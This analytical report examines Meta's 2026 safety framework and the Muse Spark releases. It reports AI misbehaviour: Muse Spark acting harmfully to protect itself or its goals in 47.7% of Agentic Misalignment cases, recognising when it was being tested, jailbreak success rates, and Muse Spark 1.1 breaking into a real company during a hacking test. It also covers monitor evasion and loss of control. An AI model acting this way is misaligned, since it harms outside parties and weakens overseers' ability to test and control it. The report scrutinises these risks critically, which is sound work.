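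The first cyber outcome used to cover only company networks with the best available defences. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, said the bar for the cyber outcomes "seems very high". Many hospitals and town councils have much weaker defences, so a model could do great damage without meeting that bar. The new version covers any environment whose security is typical of its kind. But Meta narrowed the outcome in another way by requiring the attack to cause large-scale casualties or significant financial loss, and it puts no figure on either.

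Two smaller changes address earlier criticisms. The Center for AI Policy had objected that a model had to have all the enabling capabilities to cross a threshold. Meta has dropped the word "all", and its harder cyber tests include automating any single step that currently holds attackers back. The framework also now covers a model that only matches OpenAI's best, provided it is likely to be more capable than Meta's earlier models in one of the risk areas.

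Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, and its director of alignment and risk now assign each model's risk level. Either can ask for more tests or safeguards, and releases need Wang's approval. When Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies' frameworks in 2025, only Anthropic's documented anything like a dedicated risk executive, so naming a director for risk puts Meta ahead of most of that group. But the director works under Wang, whose main job is to build the models, and nobody has an independent veto over a release that Wang wants.

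Meta also promises a preparedness report for every frontier release, open or closed. Each report should give the test results, the safeguards and the reasons for release in each risk area. It should also describe how much time and access the testers had, how comparable models performed, and any known problem that makes the tests less trustworthy, such as training that obscures a model's reasoning. If Meta leaves something out, it must explain why, as far as it safely can.

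Meta also commits to regularly assessing the danger from models that its own staff use, including those it may never release, and to giving authorities a summary "as appropriate". It will publish a model spec describing how it wants its models to behave, which will cover accepting shutdown and not seeking power by coercion. It must then test each model against the spec and publish the results. The framework gives no date for the spec.

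### What became looser

For high-risk models, the change from "do not release" to "deploy with mitigations" is smaller than it looks. Under the 2025 framework, staff were also supposed to reduce the risk to moderate, and they could presumably have released the model once they had. But the default has changed from withholding a high-risk model to releasing it once the required mitigations are in place.

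Meta used the new wording immediately. According to its *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report*, the model probably reached high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, and Meta released it after adding them. Meta removed the words "do not release" just as it was releasing a model they might have applied to, though it may well have been right that the safeguards were good enough.

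The change for critical models is larger. In 2025, Meta promised to pause development as soon as a model appeared to cross the threshold, and not to resume until it had found adequate safeguards. The new table of thresholds has no automatic pause and allows development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which Meta does not define. In the stricter text below the table, Meta requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower, and concedes that protecting such a model properly is "functionally incompatible with continued active development". Meta would probably have to halt work for a while to comply with that passage, but a manager could cite the table to justify continuing.

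The access rules also became vaguer. Meta used to specify which staff could work with critical and high-risk models, and Stelling and colleagues gave it 75% for being so specific. Meta now promises only "heightened access controls".

The 2025 framework had a loophole that let Meta downgrade a model from critical to high risk by finding other barriers to the disaster and adding them to the framework. The 2026 version has no such procedure, but Meta also has less need of one because a critical rating no longer automatically stops work.

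### One model under both versions

Suppose Meta builds a model that can break into an ordinary hospital chain's network for a tenth of what the attack would cost without AI, but that fails against the best-defended networks. Under the 2025 framework, Meta could rate the model moderate risk and publish its weights, because the relevant outcome concerned only well-defended networks. Under the 2026 framework, the model is high risk if such an attack could cause large-scale casualties. Meta would have to add safeguards before releasing the model, and would probably have to keep the weights private so that nobody could remove those safeguards.

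Further training might then enable the model to beat the best defences too, which no other tool can do. Under the 2025 version, Meta would have paused development while it investigated. Under the 2026 version, it could continue if it judged its safeguards sufficient. The new version is therefore more lenient about this stronger model, even though it is stricter about the weaker one.

The two changes can cancel out. If the old test would catch four of ten dangerous models and Meta withheld those four, the other six would reach the public. If the new test caught eight and Meta released them with safeguards that failed for half, the public would still be exposed to six: the four whose safeguards failed and the two that the test missed. If the safeguards failed for only one model in ten, the total would fall to about three. Catching more models but releasing them with safeguards therefore makes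 people safer only if the safeguards work well, and Meta itself judges whether they do.

### Two numerical rules

Unlike the 2025 framework, the new one sets several numerical thresholds, though Meta calls some of them illustrative.

For hacking, testers begin with simple "capture the flag" challenges, in which a model has to exploit a weakness to find hidden text. They measure pass@10, the chance that the model succeeds at least once in ten attempts. If the model scores below 75% in every category without guidance, Meta rates it moderate or lower. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it high and will not deploy it until testers have tried it on harder and more realistic challenges.

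A model that usually fails can still trigger the harder tests. If it solves a challenge on 13% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent, the chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.87^10, or about 25%, so its pass@10 score is about 75%. Allowing ten attempts is sensible because an attacker can also try ten times.

The model is rated high after those tests only if it reliably succeeds at something close to a real attack. For example, it might get through a simulated corporate network from start to finish, in at least one of ten attempts, without setting off any alarms, or write working code that exploits a critical flaw in popular software.

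Under the biology rule, if a model is above moderate risk, Meta wants evidence before release that the model reliably refuses dangerous requests. Meta's example is BioTIER, a test made up of requests for information that could help someone develop biological weapons. At least 80% of the model's responses must be refusals or otherwise safe, or at least 40% when testers use the usual techniques for getting around refusals.

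The second figure, a 40% minimum, is low. A model could meet it while giving unsafe responses to 60% of the requests under attack. If each attempt were independent, someone who made the same request three times would get at least one unsafe response about 94% of the time (1 − 0.4^3). Repeated attempts are not independent, an unsafe response may not be enough to produce a usable weapon, and Meta says it may raise the minimum for more capable models. But a company that wanted to prevent determined misuse would need to do much better than 40%.

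### Failures of control

Meta defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, contain or switch off an AI system that could significantly affect the world, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. The 2025 framework covered only harm that people cause on purpose. Meta now studies how AI could contribute to a catastrophe, and considers human attackers where relevant.

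It lists two outcomes. In the first, developers can no longer evaluate a system's safety before deploying it. This could happen if AI sped up research so much that new abilities appeared faster than people could test them, or if a system's behaviour in tests stopped predicting its behaviour in use. In the second, developers can no longer monitor a system in operation, because it interferes with its monitors or adapts its behaviour to avoid detection.

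Neither of these failures is itself a catastrophe. Meta chose them because many kinds of catastrophe could happen only after one of these failures, whereas nobody can list all the harms an uncontrolled system might do or predict when they would happen. The choice is hard to reconcile with Meta's own rule that a catastrophic outcome must be immediate or impossible to remedy, since a company that notices its tests no longer work can stop deploying models. Meta addresses this in a footnote, where it assumes that catastrophic harm would eventually follow if a system stopped performing as intended, and calls it unrealistic to expect a system always to perform as intended.

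That footnote is very different from LeCun's position. He also expected guardrails to fail sometimes, but thought engineers would repair them in time.

Meta tests for loss of control in two stages. The first has several checkpoints. One is whether a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. Others are whether it can selectively change its performance during a test, and whether it can pursue a competing side task without getting worse at its main one. A model that reaches any checkpoint goes on to harder tests. One of these measures whether it can do the research of a senior engineer improving AI at Meta.

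The harder tests also cover whether AI progress as a whole has accelerated. Meta suggests judging this by whether models reach the top of new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' publication. This would have to happen on at least two recent benchmarks in each of several fields, such as mathematics and science. This is a useful attempt to measure recursive self-improvement, but it would detect the acceleration only some time after it began.

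Testers also look at how a model tends to behave, because a model that can deceive people may not be likely to. Once a model has reached certain checkpoints, Meta's example thresholds require at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty under pressure, and at most 50% on a test called Agent Misalignment. A model could therefore lie in up to 60% of the MASK cases and still meet that threshold. The lowest of the five MASK scores in Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety and Preparedness Report* was 44.1%, so all five would have met it.

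Meta's own definition of the domain includes the ability to contain a system, but Meta has no threshold for a system that escapes from the company's computers. It lists escape as an emerging risk that needs more research, along with the possibility that people will rely on AI for so long that they forget how to supervise it. The list also includes nuclear and radiological weapons and AI control of physical machines, such as swarms of drones.

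Meta's plans for reducing the risk are also mostly research. They include better detection, ways of keeping models easy to monitor, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe. Stelling and colleagues had found this weakness in every framework they assessed in 2025. The new framework gives Meta a way to notice that it is losing control of a model, but few proven ways to respond.

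### Testing a model before releasing its weights

Meta chooses its tests according to how it plans to release the model. For a closed release, testers assume an attacker can only send requests and try to trick the model into answering. If Meta plans to publish the weights, testers assume an attacker can also retrain the model, so they train a version that never refuses and give it extra training in the dangerous subject to estimate the most it could do. Meta also does this for services that let customers fine-tune a model.

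Suppose a model scores 60% on the simple hacking challenges when testers give it the tools it would have in Meta's apps, and 80% after they retrain it. It would exceed the 75% trigger only as an open release. The same model can therefore have two ratings, and Meta has to update its preparedness report if it later decides to publish the weights.

Safeguards are a greater obstacle, because Meta can release the weights of a high-risk model only if its safeguards would still work after someone retrained it. Ordinary refusals do not survive retraining. Filtering dangerous material out of the training data might help, but Meta would have to show that it helped enough. The framework doesn't ban open releases of high-risk models, but they will be very hard to justify if Meta follows it carefully.

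Meta also removed a sentence from 2025 saying it intended to keep releasing models openly. It now describes sharing weights as a benefit when consistent with the framework. But it acknowledges that keeping a model closed does little to prevent loss of control, which may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use inside Meta.

### How much the law explains

Much of the new text closely follows the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* explains that the law puts its main duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Meta is far above that. The closest matches are these:

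- The law covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later modifications. Meta now uses the same number and also counts later modifications.
- The law asks whether a model will "materially contribute" to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. Meta asks whether a model is "a material factor" in an outcome.
- The law's list of dangers includes a model that evades the control of its developer or user. Meta added loss of control.
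- Large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of the risks from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025). Meta promises such summaries to "relevant authorities".
- Developers must publish the results of their risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) notes that a model card can do this. Meta's preparedness reports cover both points.
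- Large developers must review their frameworks every year, and may redact trade secrets from what they publish, as the law firm ZwillGen summarises. Meta promises the first and reserves the right to do the second.

Some of the similarities to the law are very specific. Meta's sample scenario for physical machines has them operating with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision", a phrase that also appears in the law. Meta also added extortion, one of the crimes the law names, to its outcome on large-scale fraud.

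SB 53 protects employees who take their concerns to the state attorney general or federal regulators, according to Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*. Meta's framework, however, describes only internal channels for whistleblowing. Reports go to its governance staff, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk, and the last two may have approved the model the employee is complaining about.

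European law probably also influenced the text. Meta promises to update its framework every twelve months, or sooner if it has reason to think that the framework is inadequate or that staff are not following it. The safety chapter of the EU code that Meta refused to sign in 2025 has a very similar rule. Meta is still subject to the EU's AI Act, so it had good reason to borrow from the code.

The law therefore explains most of the new definitions and reporting duties, and it may have prompted Meta to add loss of control. It explains much less about the tests, since California doesn't require a 75% trigger, a minimum rate of refusals or a model spec. The law also doesn't explain the exact date, because it had been in force for three months and Meta already had a published framework. The release of Muse Spark is a better explanation.

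SB 53 may also have encouraged Meta to soften its promises. The law fines large developers that violate their own frameworks and prohibits materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following them. A court could fairly easily establish that a company had failed to stop developing a model, but would find it much harder to show that the company had been wrong to think its safeguards were adequate. The fine is tiny for Meta, but a public finding that it had misled people about safety would be embarrassing. Nobody has published evidence that the law was the reason, and competition is at least as plausible, since Meta was trying to catch up and its rivals were weakening similar promises.

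### Outside grades

The Future of Life Institute has graded Meta more regularly than any other outside group. In the institute's first index, in 2024, Meta came last of six companies with an F (0.65 out of 4.3), as reported in Tom's Guide's *Meta gets an F in first AI safety scorecard*. Meta had no catastrophic-risk framework at the time. The institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025), published in December, gave Meta a D (1.10). Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers evidence collected until June 3, gave Meta a D+ (1.32).

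Meta's grade for safety frameworks rose from F in 2024 to D+ in December 2025 and C- in July 2026. The much larger rise, from F to D+, coincided with Meta adopting its first framework, and the one-step rise to C- coincided with the rewrite. The overall score is an average over six areas, so the rise to C- can account for only about a third of the latest improvement. Information sharing, which rose from D- to D+, contributed more.

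Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta had climbed from sixth place to fourth. Meta would have come fourth even with its old score, because xAI and the Chinese developer Z.ai, which had been just ahead of it in December, fell to 0.65 and 0.88.

The index relies on the judgement of seven experts, including Stuart Russell, who had argued with LeCun about the coffee robot in 2019. Reviewers praised Meta's threat modelling but thought its coverage of chemical and biological risks was inadequate. They also complained that the framework left "thresholds undisclosed" and gave the board no power over releases. The cyber rules do include numbers, but the complaint about thresholds is fair for the biology rules. Meta published how often a high-risk model must refuse, but not how much biological skill makes a model high risk.

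The reviewers were harsher about the softened promises. The Future of Life Institute lists Meta with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as companies that had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining frameworks "across the board", which suggests Meta was following the industry at least as much as leading it.

Meta received an F for existential safety in all three indexes, even after it added loss of control to its framework. Reviewers welcomed its new engagement with the subject. But the grade depends on a company's strategy, safety research and controls on models used internally, so a new policy alone could do little to raise it.

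## Muse Spark: a closed release, its risk tests and a breach, April–August 2026

Meta released Muse Spark on April 8, 2026, under the framework it had just rewritten. Meta rated the model high risk for chemical and biological weapons, added safeguards, and put it into its own products without publishing the weights. By July, Meta could not rule out that an updated version, Muse Spark 1.1, was also high risk for hacking. On August 5, the company confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company's systems during a test.

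### The launch

Muse Spark is the first model from Meta Superintelligence Labs, and Meta's first to reason through a problem before answering. It takes in text and images, uses software tools, and can divide a job among several agents working at the same time. The lab had spent nine months rebuilding its training methods. Meta reports in the technical version of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that it could now match Llama 4 Maverick with less than a tenth of the computing power.

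The model was competitive with its rivals but did not lead them overall. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reports that it scored 89.5% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, while the best models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google scored between 92.7% and 94.3%. It beat all three on a difficult health test. Meta admitted that the model was weaker at programming and at long independent tasks. Kahn also mentioned the specially tuned versions of Llama 4, which are a reason to want outside checks of these figures.

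Most people could use Muse Spark only through Meta's products. It powered the Meta AI app and website from the first day, and by mid-May Meta was adding it to WhatsApp, Instagram, Facebook, Messenger and its smart glasses. Meta offered a private preview of the API only to selected partners, so Kahn judged the model even more proprietary than the paid models from Meta's rivals.

### Why Meta kept the weights

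Neither of Meta's launch posts gives a reason for keeping the weights private. In the newsroom version of *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), Meta wrote only that it hoped to open-source future versions. Zuckerberg posted that the Muse family would include new open-source models, according to Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026). Slashdot's *Meta Debuts 'Muse Spark', First AI Model Under Alexandr Wang* quotes an Axios report that Meta planned to release a version of Muse Spark itself under an open-source licence. Meta therefore presented the closed release as temporary but didn't explain what would have to change first.

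Wang later gave a safety reason, telling Bloomberg that the model had "triggered some high risk areas in the course of early training", especially biological risk, according to Telecomlive. Core Memory's *Meta's AI Chief On AI Beef, New Models And Life With Zuck* (2026), published on May 13, is billed as Wang's first interview about the model, so his remark to Bloomberg probably came at least five weeks after the launch. His explanation may still be true, but it would have been more convincing on the day of the release.

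The closed release fits Meta's rules, which allow an open release of a high-risk model only if its safeguards still work after retraining. Muse Spark's safeguards are largely refusals, filters and user monitoring, and Meta didn't test them against retraining because it assumed that users would not have the weights.

Meta also had a good commercial reason for a closed release. The Next Web (2026) argued that open models give away design improvements that a company trying to catch up would rather keep. Zuckerberg had said much the same to investors in July 2025. Both motives favoured a closed release, so the decision alone can't show which mattered more. The promise to open later versions is a little awkward for Wang's account, because later versions would normally be more capable and so harder to release safely. Meta could resolve this by releasing smaller models or finding safeguards that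 are harder to remove.

### Chemical and biological weapons

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rates the model in three areas (chemical and biological weapons, hacking, and loss of control), first without safeguards and then with them.

Testers began the chemistry and biology tests with skills that both vaccine researchers and weapon makers would need. Muse Spark scored 49.7% on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, well above human experts and almost the same as GPT-5.4's 49.5%. It also did well at designing pieces of DNA on a computer. These results are hard to interpret because nobody knows what score would make a real attack feasible.

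Meta therefore worked with the contractor Faculty and other specialists on 44 tasks closer to an actual attack. Each is a step at which attackers would probably fail without help. Fifteen tasks concern chemical weapons, sixteen biological weapons, and thirteen practical matters such as planning and avoiding detection. Testers used a version of Muse Spark without the usual safety training and wrote prompts to overcome its remaining refusals. Another AI model then graded the answers using marking schemes that specialists had written. Meta called the answers to a task "possibly enabling" if they earned at least half of the points on average, and "likely enabling" if they earned at least 70%.

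Muse Spark reached at least the lower mark on 10 of the 15 chemical tasks, 8 of the 16 biological tasks and 12 of the 13 practical ones. The high rating means that Meta could not rule out that the model, without safeguards, would substantially contribute to an attack. Meta had not shown that anyone could build a weapon with Muse Spark's help.

The tests could have overstated the danger because the scores left out "critical failures", mistakes that would ruin an attempt. Meta's specialists had listed these for each task but disagreed about how to define them. An answer could therefore earn 70% of the points and still contain one. The tests could also have understated the danger, because the model had no internet access or other tools. A study comparing people who had the model with people who didn't would have been better evidence, but Meta's list of tests doesn't include one. A separate group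 of specialists read some of the answers and agreed that the model could make an attack easier. Given this uncertainty, rating the model high was the right decision.

The same results complicate Wang's explanation for the closed release. Meta also tested an unnamed open-weight model, which reached the lower mark on 8 of the chemical tasks, 9 of the biological tasks and 12 of the practical ones. Anyone could already download a model about as helpful as Muse Spark, so publishing another might have added little danger. That argument would have counted under Meta's 2025 rules. It doesn't under the 2026 rules, so Wang's reason is sound by Meta's own standard, though less persuasive to someone who thinks only the added risk matters.

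Meta did not fully assess one of its three chemical and biological outcomes, in which a skilled group develops a biological weapon with new properties. It thought the risk might be similar, but put off the full assessment until a future release required it, because Muse Spark was available only in Meta's own products and without a programming interface. That reasoning seems inconsistent with the private preview Meta had announced for its partners.

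### Whether the safeguards worked

Meta filtered dangerous material out of the training data, trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, put filters around it, and set up systems to spot people who keep making such requests. The published evidence that this worked consists mostly of refusal rates. Meta AI, the finished product built on Muse Spark, refused 98.0% of the 501 requests in BioTIER, compared with 95.4% for Claude Opus 4.6 and about 75% for GPT-5.4. When testers added five well-known tricks for getting around refusals, Meta AI still refused 92.6% to 99.2% of the requests, depending on the trick. Meta AI's results with and without the tricks were far above the framework's minimums.

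The comparison with rivals is somewhat biased in Meta's favor. Meta tested its own finished product with all its filters, but tested the other companies' models through their programming interfaces, which may lack some of the protections in their apps.

A more serious limitation is that the five tricks were fixed templates, whereas a determined attacker reads each refusal and tries something else. Meta did test a broader set of forbidden requests with an AI attacker that adapted over several turns. The attacker got past Muse Spark's refusals 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. Meta ran this test without the product's filters, and most of the requests were not about biology, so the biological safeguards could be much stronger. But Meta reported no adaptive attack on those safeguards, and wrote that it would look into one for later assessments.

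Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". It kept the details of its monitoring secret, which was reasonable because publishing them would help people avoid it. Outsiders can therefore check the refusals but have to trust Meta about the rest.

### Hacking and loss of control

Testers first measured hacking ability with Cybench, a public set of 40 capture-the-flag challenges. Muse Spark solved 65.4% on a single attempt and 79.0% within ten. On a larger set that Meta assembled, it solved 86.4% within ten attempts. Both ten-attempt scores were high enough to trigger the framework's harder tests.

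Irregular, an independent company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, ran some of the harder challenges. Muse Spark solved 19 of 27 challenges that each required a single skill, but none of the ten scenarios that required moving through several connected computers. It sometimes broke into the first computer but could not get from there to the next. Charlemagne Labs, another contractor, tested how well the model could run a scam, with a second AI playing the victim. Muse Spark did slightly better than the open-weight models in the comparison.

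Meta rated the hacking risk moderate even without safeguards, and the evidence for this was good. An outside company ran the most realistic tests, and the model failed all of them. Meta added safeguards anyway. In its faster mode, Meta AI refused 30.3% of harmless questions about computer security, while the model alone refused 11.0%. Meta's willingness to turn away so many legitimate questions suggests that it did not care only about its product.

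Meta also rated the risk of loss of control as moderate or lower before safeguards. Its testers first examined whether Muse Spark could speed up AI research so much that Meta's tests would fall behind. On programming tasks that would take a person more than an hour, the model scored 42.9%, below the roughly 50% that Meta considers a warning sign. It won a medal in 15.8% of a set of machine-learning competitions, where Meta's threshold is 60%. It had up to 24 hours for each competition but usually submitted its work after about four. Testers also found that it struggled to pursue a hidden goal without doing worse at its main task.

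The results on the model's behavior were less comforting. The Agentic Misalignment test checks whether an AI agent will act harmfully to protect itself or its goals. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Meta called this rate acceptable, and it was just within the framework's limit, but a limit that loose provides little reassurance. Meta's stronger argument was that Muse Spark could not do much damage and that Meta AI did not yet let it act with much independence.

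Apollo Research, an outside tester, found that Muse Spark recognised it was being tested more often than any other model Apollo had examined. Good results on honesty and misalignment tests are therefore weaker evidence of how the model behaves with ordinary users.

### From Muse Spark to Muse Spark 1.1

At the launch, Meta had announced a slower "Contemplating" mode, in which several agents work on one hard problem. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), dated June 3, gives the mode the same ratings as the original. Meta retested the mode's refusals and its knowledge of biology and chemistry, which had improved in places. It did not retest the mode's ability to hack as an agent, which it assumed was unchanged because people could use the mode only in a chat window, without the tools that hacking requires. That is sensible for a chat window, but it leaves open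 what the same system could do with tools.

Two results got worse. The share of BioTIER requests that the system did not refuse rose from 2.0% to 4.6%, and its MASK honesty score fell from 89.1% to 82.5%. Neither result came close to crossing a limit in the framework.

Muse Spark 1.1, released on July 9 and described in Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), was a much bigger step. *Meta releases latest update of AI model Muse Spark* (Weiss, 2026) reported Meta's claim that the model surpassed earlier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Meta also opened it to outside developers, who could give it tools and build agents with it. Meta based its risk assessment on this use because developers could do more with the model than people using Meta's apps could.

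| | Muse Spark (April) | Contemplating (June) | Muse Spark 1.1 (July) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological risk before safeguards | High | High | High |
| Hacking risk before safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | High not ruled out |
| Loss-of-control risk | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
| All three risks after safeguards | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
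| Biology requests refused (BioTIER) | 98.0% | 95.4% | 97.7% |
| Hacking challenges solved on one attempt (Cybench) | 65.4% | No new test | 92.9% |
| Multi-computer attacks completed | 0% | No new test | 0.5% |
| Honesty under pressure (MASK) | 89.1% | 82.5% | 95.7% |

The new version was far better at hacking. It nearly solved Cybench, and its success rate at finding flaws in real open-source software rose from 43.5% to 59.0%. It still completed attacks across several computers in only 0.5% of attempts, compared with 26.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Meta could have used that figure to argue for another moderate rating, but it read the mixed results more cautiously and decided that it could not rule out high risk.

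Meta then added safeguards against misuse for hacking and again rated the remaining risk moderate or lower. In Meta's own test, 2.8% of requests for help with cyberattacks succeeded with Muse Spark 1.1, compared with 39.1% with GPT-5.5 and 42.5% with Claude Opus 4.8. Muse Spark 1.1 also did best by a wide margin on a public test of the same kind, which matters because a company can design its own test to suit its product.

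Its behaviour as an agent seemed to improve just as much. The rate of harmful actions in Agentic Misalignment fell from 47.7% to 1.1%, though the score alone can't show whether training made the model safer or the model learned to recognise this well-known test. The exact size of some improvements is also uncertain, because some of Meta's July figures for the original Muse Spark differ from those it gave in April. For example, Meta gave the success rate of the adaptive attack as 44.6% in April but 25.2% in July.

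### The break-in

Less than a month later, The Information reported that Muse Spark 1.1 had broken into an unnamed company during a test and altered its internal systems. Meta confirmed the break-in on August 5, the day it launched a coding agent to compete with OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Reuters' *Meta says AI hacked company after evaluation misconfiguration* (2026) reports that Meta blamed Irregular, which had misconfigured the test environment and accidentally given the model internet access. The model had then "exploited a security vulnerability in a third-party service".

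Irregular told Reuters that this was the same problem with its test environment that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. Irregular denied that the model had escaped from a sandbox or done anything sophisticated. It said that no issues remained open and that it was writing a paper on how to run such tests safely.

Meta was the third large developer to disclose such an incident within weeks. OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face in July. Anthropic then checked its own tests and found that its models had broken into three organisations. OpenAI's agents reached the internet by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, while Meta's and Anthropic's models had internet access because people had made a mistake.

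Irregular was therefore probably right that nothing escaped. But the mistake explains only how the model reached the other company, not why it attacked. The test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model is supposed to break into computer systems, so it may have thought the company's computers were part of the exercise. Or it may have understood that they were real and carried on. Meta's statement included neither the model's instructions nor a record of its reasoning, so outsiders could not tell which had happened. If the model was confused, clearer instructions and a properly closed network might prevent a repeat. The incident would be much stronger evidence of the problem that Meta's loss-of-control tests are meant to detect if the model knew it was attacking a real company.

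In either case, the safeguards behind the "moderate or lower" rating were of little use here, because they protect against people who misuse Meta's products. Testers often weaken or remove a model's refusals to find out what it can do, so it may be at its most dangerous before any customer has it. The network around the test then has to contain the model, and somebody has to watch what it does. Katie Moussouris, founder of the security company Luta Security, was surprised that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had not been watching in real time, according to *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI to admit* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

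Muse Spark 1.1 got into a real company even though it almost never completed Irregular's multi-computer hacking scenarios. One unsophisticated attack doesn't show that the scenarios were too hard, but many real systems have weaker defences than a demanding test. The break-in suggests that high was a better rating for Meta to give the model than moderate.

### The senator's questions

On August 7 Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester wrote to Zuckerberg and asked for a written reply by September 7. In her letter, Blunt Rochester (2026) called such mistakes by testing partners "unacceptable when the stakes are this high" and argued for federal standards on testing, containment and disclosure. She also described the break-ins as a pattern of "malicious behavior". The public facts about Meta's case did not establish malice, because nobody outside the companies knew what the model had been trying to do.

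Answers to many of her questions would settle that. She asked for the full instructions, complete transcripts of the test, and an explanation of how Meta had worked out the model's aims. She also asked whether removing its safeguards had encouraged the attack, and whether Meta had rerun the test under different conditions.

The senator also asked when Meta first noticed the attack, when it told the victim, and whether anyone had been monitoring the test. She asked who at Meta can approve running a model with weaker refusals, and whether any Meta model had gained unauthorised access to outside systems before. Finally, she asked what behaviour Meta expects from more capable models, including attempts to copy their own weights or resist shutdown, and how it tests for such behaviour.

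Meta told Osmonbekov that it would publish a "full retrospective" once it had all the facts.

### How Meta applied its rules

Meta's conduct had improved a good deal since Llama 4, when it published no results from its biological weapons tests. For Muse Spark it published dozens of test results, including some that made the model look bad. It ran the harder hacking tests when the framework called for them, and in July it raised the hacking rating although it could have defended a lower one. Meta had written these commitments itself, and following them took time and money.

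Meta went ahead with all three releases despite the high ratings, finding each time that its safeguards had reduced the risk enough. The April decision was made mainly by Wang, who was also responsible for building the model, and the director of alignment and risk. They consulted the company's legal, policy, risk and compliance teams. They had considerable freedom, because Meta treats many of the numerical limits in its loss-of-control tests as reference points that inform the rating without deciding it. They may have been right every time, but nobody has yet seen them turn down a release that Meta wanted. Meta came closest to making a sacrifice when it kept the weights private, which also suited its business.

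A smaller doubt concerns timing, because Meta referred readers to its full safety results on April 8, but the published report is dated April 28. Meta may simply have revised an earlier version. Before the launch, it had also given early versions of Muse Spark to a small share of its users, after preliminary tests and with the chemical and biological safeguards switched on. The framework allows this.

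Meta made a more specific promise in its April report: to disclose relevant incidents from the development or early release of future frontier models in those models' preparedness reports. In the governance section of the July report, Meta wrote that a few outside users had early access to Muse Spark 1.1, but it mentioned no incident. If the break-in happened before July 9 and Meta knew about it, that section should have covered it. If Meta learned of it later, the omission was innocent, but it would matter whether the company then updated the report, which the July 9 version can't show. Meta's first statement did not give the date of the test.

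## Zuckerberg's balance-of-power answer to existential risk, August 2026

Zuckerberg published *The Future is for Everyone*, a 6,500-word essay, on Meta's website on August 10, 2026, five days after Meta confirmed that one of its models had broken into another company. He argued that people can keep control of superintelligence by spreading it so widely that its holders check one another. He took existential risk more seriously than in anything he had published before, but his own figure for self-improving AI undermines his proposed remedy.

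Zuckerberg had outlined the argument in a Wall Street Journal article on July 28, *The AI Future Is for Everyone* (2026). According to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer* (2026), he thought broad access to powerful AI would help with threats such as hacking. For other threats, including biological risks, he wanted governments and other institutions to coordinate on deploying advanced models responsibly. In *The Valley Is Terrified of AI*, Battelle (2026) saw him as joining Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, who had recently warned that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could not be trusted with the power they were gaining.

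### The argument

The August essay is long and covers jobs, data centres and China as well as safety. Its central argument has four steps:

1. People's values conflict, and there is no single right answer to how everyone should live.
2. Any single superintelligence would have to put some values above others, so it could not be benevolent to everyone.
3. People and institutions with competing interests check one another, as long as none of them is far stronger than the rest.
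4. The foundation of safety is therefore to distribute superintelligence widely and let each person direct their own.

The first step is true, and the second is true in a narrow sense, since no court or constitution satisfies everyone either. But an AI system can disappoint some people without endangering anyone. Developers can also aim for something more modest than perfect benevolence, such as a system that people can correct and switch off. In *The Future is for Everyone Meta*, a post on a personal blog, Daly objects that Zuckerberg offers only two options, control by an elite or distribution by Meta. Governments could instead require independent audits or make companies pay for the harm their products cause, and neither would need a central AI.

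In 2024 Zuckerberg told Patel that existential risk was a fair point but that Meta was concentrating on everyday harms. In August 2026 he gave existential risk its own section and wrote that AI might gain enough control to put "humanity in peril".

His answer had changed much less. As in his 2024 letter, he wanted to spread the technology widely and rely on defenders to have more computing power than attackers. In July 2025, Nolan had reported Zuckerberg's warning that Meta must be careful about what it open-sources. Now he admitted only briefly that releasing capable models has risks, and wrote in the same sentence that the most dangerous scenario was leading labs training powerful models and "keeping them for themselves".

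### One lawyer or a billion

Zuckerberg supports the third step with thought experiments. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would have an unfair advantage in court even with a bad case. If everyone had one, he thinks, justice would be fairer than it is now, when one side can often afford much better lawyers. One person with a superintelligence for hacking could break into almost any computer system, but if everyone had one, the same AI would find and repair the flaws, and all systems would become more secure.

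In the legal example, two equally good lawyers produce a fair result because a neutral judge decides between them and the police enforce the decision, but nobody has that authority over rival superintelligences. Daly also points out that tireless lawyers could keep filing motions against each other, which would make the case more expensive without changing who wins.

Meta's pricing plan also weakens the example. Zuckerberg promises a free version for billions of people and an auction for those who want more computing power. A landlord who can outbid a tenant would then have the better superintelligent lawyer, much as the landlord can hire the better human one today.

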